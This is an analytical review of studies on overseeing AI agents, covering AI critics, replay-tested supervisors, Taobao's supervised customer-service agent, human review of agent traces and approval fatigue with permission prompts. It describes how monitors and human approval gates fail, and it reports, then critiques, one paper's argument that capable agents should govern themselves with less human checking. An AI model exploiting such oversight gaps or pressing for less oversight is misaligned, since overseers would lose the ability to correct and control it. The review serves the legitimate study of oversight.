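| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
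| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the baseline for any agent. The MiniMax agent lost at least 30 points on GAIA even with the best variant. The Qwen agent seems to have lost ground on GAIA too, although it failed 81% of those tasks at baseline, so a high failure rate is no guarantee of a gain. (With only 30 tasks, GAIA could reliably reveal changes of 12 points or more, and of the losses there only MiniMax's is clearly that large.)

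The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, for the Qwen agent on ALFWorld with warnings. This is smaller than the four-point change the test could reliably detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it more as evidence that the warnings helped than as a measure of how much.

Most of the damage seems to have occurred at the start of a run. In every spoiled HotPotQA run that the team examined, the agent would have answered correctly at once, but the critic intervened in the first step or two. In one run, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it already had the right name, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent began to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

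The MiniMax agent did this often. Its share of HotPotQA runs without an answer rose from 3% to 46%, which would be enough to explain its whole loss. The fixed limit of 15 steps therefore probably made the critic look worse than it would have if the agent had been given extra steps after each interruption.

Interrupting the Qwen agent when the critic chose to worked little better than interrupting it equally often at random. The agent answered 51% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with the critic, 49% with random interruptions and 57% with no interruptions. When the critic could intervene only after step five, the agent answered 53% correctly. The same rule did not help the agent on ALFWorld, where its success rate with late rollbacks was 4.3%, below the baseline of 5.8%.

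More detailed feedback had mixed effects. When the team replaced the standard warning with a short, case-specific explanation written by the agent's own model, the Qwen agent's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, while the MiniMax agent's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks runs by risk, so a good AUROC doesn't show what the agent will do after a warning.

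The study's success rates are safer evidence than its counts of recoveries and disruptions. An appendix totals these counts for each agent on HotPotQA and GAIA, but they don't fit the success rates. For the GLM agent, it lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions among 323 cases, which would be a gain of 14 points, but the agent gained nothing on either benchmark. The appendix also gives MiniMax a ratio of 7.3 disruptions to each recovery, but lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which is about one to one.

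### Perfect prediction, or another attempt

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the gains on HotPotQA from a critic that never raised a false alarm, by counting only its interventions in runs that failed at baseline. The gains were 7.7 points for the Qwen agent, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. With no disruptions, the gain is $p \cdot r$, so the Qwen agent's recovery rate was only 18%. Better prediction can't raise that rate, which would take a more useful intervention than undoing a step or asking the agent to think again.

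Letting the agent finish two separate runs and keeping the better one had a higher maximum gain than interrupting a run, at 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points for the three agents. A perfect choice between two finished runs gives the same result as retrying every failed task, so starting again rescued more failures than interrupting did for each agent. Choosing between finished runs also leaves them unchanged, so a correct answer can't be spoiled partway through.

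These ceilings assume a judge who always recognises the better run. In a small trial, the critic acted as judge and picked the better run in 7 of 11 cases for the GLM agent and 2 of 8 for the Qwen agent. Two full runs take twice as much computing, and this approach only works where nothing irreversible happens before the choice. The refund agent could prepare two decisions for someone to compare, as long as neither run sends any money.

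The team argues that $r$ and $d$ depend mostly on the agent, but *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) suggests that the choice of overseer matters too. On 50 coding tasks, of which the agent solved 15 alone, a trained overseer called HiSentinel rescued eight failing runs and spoiled one successful run, raising the total solved to 22. Another overseer, SWE-PRM, rescued one and spoiled six. By the formula, HiSentinel would help an agent that fails more than 23% of the time, while SWE-PRM would help only an agent that fails more than 93% of the time. These estimates rest on only nine changed results for HiSentinel and seven for SWE-PRM, but it is hard to see how the agent alone could explain such a large difference.

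### What a pilot of 50 tasks can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend first running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$, then turning on the overseer only if $p$ is above the threshold by a safe margin. They report that their own 50-task pilot on ALFWorld correctly predicted a gain on the full set.

It got the direction right but not the size. The agent succeeded on 10.7% of the pilot tasks but only 5.8% of the full set. With that lower rate and the pilot's values of $r$ and $d$, the formula gives a gain of 8 points, but the actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

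The estimate of $d$ also came from very few runs. The pilot's figures are consistent with three rounds of 50 tasks, or 150 runs. If so, the critic spoiled nine of the 16 runs that would have succeeded without it and rescued 16 of the other 134. With only 16 runs to estimate it from, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. If the critic had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9, in either direction, would happen about one time in four.

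The refund desk has the opposite problem, too few failures. Its agent fails 10% of the time, so a pilot of 50 requests contains only about five failures to estimate $r$ from. If the supervisor corrects two of them, the estimate is 40%, but the true rate could be anything from 5% to 85%. If he also spoils one of the 45 good requests, $d$ could be anything from nearly zero to 12%. With the least favourable values in both ranges, the gate would help only an agent that fails more than 69% of the time, while with the most favourable values it would help almost any agent.

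A 50-task pilot will still show whether an overseer harms the refund agent as much as the critic harmed the MiniMax agent. To tell a small gain from a small loss, the shop has to collect failures deliberately. It could take 50 past requests that the agent got wrong and 50 that it got right, estimate $r$ from the first group and $d$ from the second, and use the failure rate from its ordinary records as $p$. The agent should first repeat the failed requests without the overseer, since some will come out right the second time.

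### Replacing one action and replaying the rest

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a test of this kind around a simulated back office, similar to the refund desk, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, email customers and adjust stock. The agents are small, inexpensive models, and their failed runs average about 66 steps.

The overseers, called supervisors in the paper, each watch a recorded run. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor sees the run so far and the next action, and either allows that action or substitutes another. It may intervene once per run and is not told whether the run will fail.

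If the supervisor intervenes, the software recreates the situation just before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each response exactly matches the recording. It then carries out the supervisor's action, and the same agent continues alone to the end, five times. As a control, the software also replays the agent's original action from the same point, with five continuations. The supervisor's score is the success rate after its own action minus the success rate after the agent's original action. This subtraction removes the successes that the agent would have reached by trying again.

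In one case, the recorded run failed because the agent's email to a customer was missing something. When asked afterwards what they would have changed, several models sent a corrected email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund issued before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, whereas it succeeded in three of five with the original €2.66.

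Five models supervised 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The net score subtracts five points for each intervention, so 20 interventions count as much as one lost run. The last column assumes the same rates but with only 10% of runs heading for failure.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in failing runs | False alarms | Net score | Net score if 10% fail |
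|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | +2.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | +2.0 |

All five supervisors corrected more runs than they spoiled. Their actions were specific to the case, whereas Vasudev's critic could only undo a step or advise the agent to reconsider. Again, noticing a failing run was easier than repairing it. The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but the best of them raised the success rate of those runs by less than half.

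The false alarms did almost no harm. Across the 25 good runs, interventions had an effect of between zero and +0.8 points before the charge. Canale and Soulis found that the supervisor had usually just replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent then finished the task as usual. They had kept only good runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time on replay. Less stable successes would be easier to spoil, so an ordinary desk should expect a somewhat higher disruption rate.

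The five-point penalty is a choice, but the supervisors rank in the same order with no penalty or a 20-point one. The penalty applies to interventions, not to reading. The supervisors checked between nine and 11 pending actions per run on average. This takes little compute for a small model, but a person who spent two minutes on each action would need about 20 minutes per run.

It isn't clear how far these gains extend to stronger agents. Two-thirds of the failing runs came from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a better model, which passed 92% of the tasks on its first attempt, but found only three tasks in 70 that it failed repeatedly. On replay without correction, it passed even those 60% to 80% of the time. For an agent like that, most failures may be due to chance, and a second attempt could help as much as a supervisor.

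### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Someone choosing an AI supervisor might pick the model that best explains past failures. Canale and Soulis tested this approach by giving four of the supervisors the same 62 failing runs again. This time they showed the models the whole run, told them it had failed, and let them replace an action at any step.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored much higher with hindsight (+45.2 points) than live (+30.6). The other three models showed no clear difference, though Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher live.

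Sol's live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with fewer than half for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still makes the later decision and can make the same mistake. With hindsight, Sol placed its correction where the mistake was. The gap between live and hindsight performance is large for one model out of four, which is a reason to test supervisors on live runs, but not to expect that good explainers generally make poor supervisors.

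A human supervisor on the refund desk can also write a sentence about what went wrong. This test removes that option because its software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so that a model can't pass instructions to the agent.

### A monitor compared with refusing at random

Some monitors withhold suspicious-looking answers instead of correcting them. If the shop counts only the wrong answers that reach customers, such a monitor will always seem to help, because a withheld answer is never counted as wrong. Even by refusing a third of all requests at random, the agent could cut its wrong refunds by about a third.

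Gurram therefore compared a monitor against random refusals at the same rate. The monitor makes the agent give up after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random refusals would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor withholding wrong answers more often than chance would.

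Even those four points were uncertain, because the scoring compared answers with descriptions of the tasks rather than with correct results. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks with a program that recomputes the right answer. The agent without the monitor had got 100 wrong out of 186 tasks on which the monitor had withheld an answer, whereas random refusals would have caught about 130 wrong answers. He has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced false answers from every agent that called tools.

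The agent without the monitor had also answered 86 of those 186 tasks correctly. Those 86 count as disruptions in a two-by-two table, since the customer with a valid request gets no refund, but any measure that counts only wrong answers leaves them out.

Poor scoring can hide a large effect in a paired test as well. In Gurram's experiment with planted mistakes, the error rate rose 22 points when measured using recomputed answers. A panel of three AI judges put the rise at 2.5 points for the same runs. A simple text match found fewer errors with the planted mistakes than without them, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the task description.

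### When nobody can run the case twice

All of these tests repeat a task from the same starting point. The shop can restore its database from a copy, but it can't repeat the conversation with a customer who has already received her money and closed the chat.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing et al., 2026) proposes a method that needs only one run per case. Each time the agent reaches a decision that could be reviewed, the software randomly either sends it to review or lets it proceed. After enough runs, reviewed and unreviewed decisions of the same type differ only by chance and by the review itself. Researchers can then estimate how reviewing one type of decision affects the final outcome, or compare a policy such as "review every cancellation" with no review.

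Researchers tested review of an agent's tool calls on two benchmarks. In simulated retail support, review raised the success rate for several types of order handling. On the other benchmark, the effect varied with the agent and the skill the task required. These results suggest that review may improve performance at some decisions and harm it at others, which an average for the whole agent would hide.

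Unlike replay, this method lets half of the decisions in the experiment go ahead without review, so the shop would have to limit it to amounts it can afford to lose. The method also can't fill in the two-by-two table, because it shows only one outcome for each case. A rise from 90% to 96% could mean six recoveries and no disruptions per 100 cases, or ten recoveries and four disruptions.

Sawarni and colleagues also assume that what happens in one run doesn't affect another. That may not hold when one supervisor reviews every run, because a long queue can make the supervisor rush.

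### The simulated cost of human checkpoints

In *The Intervention Penalty* (2026), Ramirez and Plajutin suggest that frequent human checkpoints harm a coding agent much as micromanagement harms an employee. They argue that agents that are capable enough should work under "structured self-governance" instead of having each action overseen. In their simulation, how often people intervened may have predicted the loss of performance better than the remaining differences in capability did.

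The penalty is their hypothesis, and they write it into the model before running the simulation. The drop in performance as interventions become more frequent therefore follows from their assumptions and is not a finding about people. Comparing how well intervention frequency and agent capability predict performance is more informative, but that result also depends on the numbers they choose. Suppose each intervention lowers the score by two points and runs have between zero and 20 interventions. Interventions can then make a difference of up to 40 points, so if the agents differ in capability by only 10 points, frequency will be the better predictor. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, interventions make a difference of at most five points, and capability will be the better predictor for the same agents.

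Some measurements support the idea, although they come only from an AI agent with automatic interruptions. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted the Qwen agent at random on 20% of its steps, its score on HotPotQA fell from 57.0% to 48.3%, and at 50% of steps it fell to 41.7%. However, those interruptions contained no information about the task, so a supervisor who reads the case should do better.

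Frequency also can't explain why the two overseers of coding agents had opposite effects. *Learning When and How to Intervene* counts 242 interventions by HiSentinel and 284 by SWE-PRM on the same 50 tasks, and classes 45% of HiSentinel's and 1% of SWE-PRM's as beneficial. The agent solved seven more tasks with HiSentinel than it did alone, and five fewer with SWE-PRM.

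## What human overseers add to an agent's results

Nearly all the overseers in those tests were AI models. Researchers who study human overseers rarely run the same tasks with and without them, and the largest experiment has no results for the agent working alone.

### Taobao's supervised agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that chatted with customers directly, while 345 others worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats. They seem to include the two weeks before the experiment, because the analysis uses 15,172 working days and 647 people could work at most 10,999 days in 17 days.

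The agent handled only routine problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Its supervisors answered all other customers themselves and could take over the agent's chats at any time. A monitoring algorithm also transferred a chat to the supervisor when the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers in the control group answered both routine and other chats without the agent.

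Overall, chats became about 3% shorter with no clear change in quality. Routine chats became about 15% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers with routine chats who came back with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which compared days, but it was when the researchers compared hours.

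The chats that the agent never touched improved slightly, becoming 2% shorter and receiving ratings 0.09 points higher. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often than the control group did, which suggests that the agent had freed some of their attention. Pay may also have mattered, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus for these chats but seems to have paid for routine ones by volume alone.

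The agent started 11,069 chats, and a person took over in 65% of them. The table compares these chats with similar ones that control workers handled alone. The paper states its logarithmic estimates of chat length as if they were percentages, so the lengths below have been converted and differ from those in its text.

| What happened in the chat | Share of agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
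|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed it over because the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm handed it over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When a request was beyond the agent, a person could take over and leave the customer as satisfied as if a person had handled it from the start. Takeovers mostly failed with frustrated customers. The algorithm tended to flag these customers late in the chat, and supervisors then sent fewer messages than after a technical handover (an average of 8.9, compared with 10.0) and offered fewer solutions. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on the study, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop,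 Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

The table probably makes these rescues look worse than they were. A chat is in the second row because the customer became upset, while the matched control chats include customers who stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would have given a person a low rating too.

Frustrated customers also account for little of the overall fall in ratings. If we weight each row by its share of chats, the total fall is 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 that Wang and colleagues measured. About two-thirds of the 0.45 comes from chats that nobody took over. Those customers were no more likely to come back, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have, but in a way they liked less.

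This experiment compares a supervised agent with people working alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of oversight. Isolating it would require a group of chats in which the agent had nobody to hand over to. The chats in the last row can't serve as that group, because they are only the ones in which neither the algorithm nor the supervisor intervened. The supervisors probably added a lot, since the agent couldn't handle 44% of the chats, but nobody measured how much. A newer agent would probably need to hand over fewer chats.

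### How well people find an agent's mistakes

On Taobao, an algorithm detected most of the mistakes, but many overseers have to find mistakes themselves in the agent's trace, the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of oversight, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone.

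In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could see the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The participant and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

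Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays of finished work:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps.
- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes a task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have done worst because an outline of sensible steps can easily hide a step that the agent carried out badly.

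In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a display that added the specification to the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with each display, half of which were wrong, and could search the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | With specification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
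| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy is too small to mean much in a study of this size. It arose because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the specification. The specification also made people faster and more confident, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

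People checking code were overconfident too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

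Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

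The researchers chose defects that were hard to see, so 28 in 71 is not an estimate of how many errors people catch in ordinary work. The result still suggests that the refund desk shouldn't treat its supervisor's confidence as evidence that he is catching the agent's mistakes.

### When a person and an agent beat the agent alone

People can miss many errors and still improve the result. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent alone, a person alone and the two together on 27 web tasks, such as finding an order in a shop's records. The agent displayed each step for up to five seconds and then carried it out unless the person objected. The person could take over at any point and hand control back later.

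The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48% of tasks alone and 95% with a person. People working alone completed 89% and took 9.9 steps per task, compared with 1.1 when they worked with this agent. A much weaker agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, completed 4% alone and 81% with a person, which is less than people completed on their own.

Three of the researchers played the human overseer, and they knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. The person and agent together scored 47 points higher than the agent alone, a gain too large to be luck. Their lead over the person alone is small, at about five attempts in 81 if each researcher did every task. The overseers mostly stepped in when the agent was visibly stuck or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. Such mistakes are much easier to spot than an estimated youth price.

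Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested less clear-cut tasks in *Collaborative Gym*. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, summaries of earlier research for a paper, or analyses of data tables. They preferred the joint result to what the agent produced alone for 86% of travel plans, 66% of research summaries and 74% of data analyses.

The participants were judging work they had helped shape. The agent working alone also had only their opening request, not the preferences they mentioned later. Part of the gain therefore came from telling the agent more about what they wanted, which they could have done without oversight by writing a fuller request.

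The same researchers also ran the tasks with an AI model playing the user and a limit of 30 steps, and the agent and simulated user often ran out of steps. With GPT-4o as the agent, adding the simulated user lowered the share of travel-planning runs that produced a plan from 87% to 74%, but raised the average quality of finished plans from 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale from zero to one. If we count a missing plan as zero, the average falls slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49. All sessions with real users produced a result.

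In a smaller comparison with professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred a version in which the person and the agent could act at any time over one in which both had to wait their turn.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) tests the web agent from the trace studies on 162 questions from GAIA, the general assistant benchmark, with another AI model in place of the human. That model was either more capable than the agent's own or equally capable but given extra information about the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count the agent among the systems that performed better with a human in the loop than alone. The test shows what a more capable or better-informed helper can add, but not whether a person would notice when to help.

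### When people make the result worse

Earlier research with simpler systems was less encouraging. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) reports an experiment from autumn 2021 in which 292 ETH Zurich students predicted how other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

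When students couldn't adjust the model's recommendation, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points but made their final predictions less accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that students were least likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. Students also reported more confidence in their predictions when they could adjust the recommendations.

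A single prediction is much simpler than an agent's run, and the students probably had little information that the model lacked. The experiment still shows that letting people correct a system can make them more willing to use it without making it more accurate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed over 100 experiments and compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

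Most of those experiments predate generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

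Comparing joint work with the better of the human alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, because an organization doesn't always know in advance which will do better. When the two are close, picking the higher score after the fact also favors whichever was lucky. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and both reviews cover many kinds of joint work besides oversight. Still, they show why a gain over people alone, which is what many firms measure, doesn't mean that adding a person improves on the AI alone.

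### What the person knows, and whether they can tell

These results suggest that people improve an agent's work when they have knowledge the agent lacks and can tell when it is wrong. The CowPilot researchers knew how to find an order and could see the agent looking in the wrong place. The ETH students probably had little knowledge that the model lacked, and they were least likely to correct its worst errors.

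To improve an agent's result, an overseer must both notice an error and be able to correct it. The three people who noticed the problem with the estimated youth price didn't find the right figure. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects could probably have repaired them if someone had pointed them out.

On the refund desk, the supervisor might know that a courier's van was stolen that morning. If a customer says her parcel never came but the system lists it as delivered, he has a reason the agent lacks to believe her. If he sees only the order record and returns policy that the agent has already read, he can improve the decision only by reading them better. Timing also matters, because a supervisor who could have settled a complaint early may be unable to win the customer back after she has had a long argument with the agent.

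The shop could also record the theft in the order database. The agent would then make the right decision by itself, and the supervisor would have one less thing to add.

### Whether the gain survives stronger agents

The CowPilot and Collaborative Gym results come from models released in 2024, and an agent that already completes 95% of its tasks can't gain another 47 points. As the agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of the overseer's objections will also be mistaken. With the ordinary trace in the third study, participants rejected 54% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. At those rates, a reviewer of 100 answers would reject:

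| Wrong answers in 100 | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |

If only five answers are wrong, nearly three-quarters of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. But the 8% comes from just two rejected answers, and people may object less often once they learn that the agent is usually right. They may also check less carefully and catch fewer errors.

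A person's preferences and private knowledge should lose less of their value as agents become more capable. In the first trace study, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants disagreed about whether the right answer used the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less. Even a more capable agent couldn't know where the family lived unless somebody told it. It could ask, but then the person would be supplying information rather than checking the agent's work.

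Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The small improvement on Taobao's other chats also suggests a benefit from dividing the work, because the supervisors gave more attention to customers the agent couldn't serve.

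OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, provides some recent evidence from stronger agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

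OpenAI concludes that its agents still need significant human steering to succeed. The figure shows that people were actively involved in much of the successful work, even with some of the most capable agents available, but not that those tasks would have failed without their help. A researcher might have stepped in to correct an error, to save time, or to ask for something different.

The figure also covers only the successes. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeeded and 33 of those involved an intervention. If people also intervened in 30 of the 40 failures, tasks with an intervention succeeded 52% of the time and tasks without one 73%. If they intervened in only ten of the failures, the rates are 77% and 47%. Both cases fit OpenAI's statement. Even the full counts wouldn't show what effect the interventions had, because people are more likely to step in when a task is already going badly. Skipping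 some interventions at random, as Sawarni and colleagues do with reviews, is one way the effect could be measured.

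## How many requests one person can judge properly

In those studies, participants who searched agents' work for mistakes each judged only a handful of answers or programs. A supervisor at a busy approval gate might judge hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and may get worse at spotting the harmful ones as the shift goes on. If so, sending him more requests can reduce the number of harmful ones he stops, as well as lengthen the queue.

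### One harmful action in 200

Suppose the shop's agents propose 1,000 actions a day and one in 200 is harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster. The supervisor catches 80% of harmful actions when he is fresh and 30% when he is tired, and he tires after 100 requests. If he reviews every action, he sees on average 0.5 harmful actions while fresh and 4.5 while tired, so he catches an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.75 of the day's five harmful actions.

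The shop could instead have software rank the actions by risk and send him only the top tenth. He would then be fresh for every request, but he could catch a harmful action only if the software had ranked it in that top tenth.

| What the supervisor receives | Requests | Harmful actions among them | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Riskiest tenth, good ranking | 100 | 4 | 3.2 |
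| Riskiest tenth, poor ranking | 100 | 2 | 1.6 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sending the supervisor a tenth of the requests catches more harmful actions than sending him all of them only if that tenth contains at least 44% of the harmful ones. With a good ranking, one in 25 of the requests he reads is harmful, instead of one in 200. When he receives every request, he could approve them all unread and still be right 99.5% of the time, so experience gives him little reason to read carefully.

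### Why attention falls

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how often people notice occasional targets as they keep watching for them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace laboratory research on it to experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. The decline in those experiments was clear after the first half hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

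Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, become more reluctant to report a target they are unsure about, or stop looking for a while. Rarer targets do seem to make people less willing to report. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people saw rows of six disks and had to say when one was slightly larger than the rest, which happened on anywhere from 2% to 36% of trials. When targets were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms.

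Unlike the brief flashes used as targets in the laboratory, an approval request stays on the screen until the supervisor answers it. He will see every request, though he may miss what is wrong with it, so the laboratory figures may not apply to him.

The supervisor on the refund desk also sees a proposed answer before he forms his own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The supervisor would make the first error if he approved a bad refund the agent proposed, and the second if he ignored a suspicious case because the monitor hadn't flagged it.

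A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured the first kind of error. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

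### What people do with permission prompts

Both effects would lead people to approve too readily, and users of coding agents do approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people accept 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already named the problem *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

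A high approval rate doesn't prove that an overseer is tired, since a perfect overseer in the refund example would approve 99.5% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to say no. But they often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with.

Planting a request that people ought to reject gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

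Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, a product feature in which an AI classifier replaces most prompts, and it reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison omits how often the classifier and the testers would have blocked harmless commands. The testers also knew they were being evaluated and worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. People protecting their own files might read more carefully. Unless Anthropic randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, some of the later decline may have come from people who click quickly, since they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

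Even so, the low rate at the start of sessions matters more than the later decline, because a long shift can't explain it. If the refund supervisor caught 17% of harmful actions in his first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, he would stop about 0.3 harmful actions a day when every action reached him, and about 0.4 with the good ranking from the example. Fewer requests would help, but he would still miss most of the harm.

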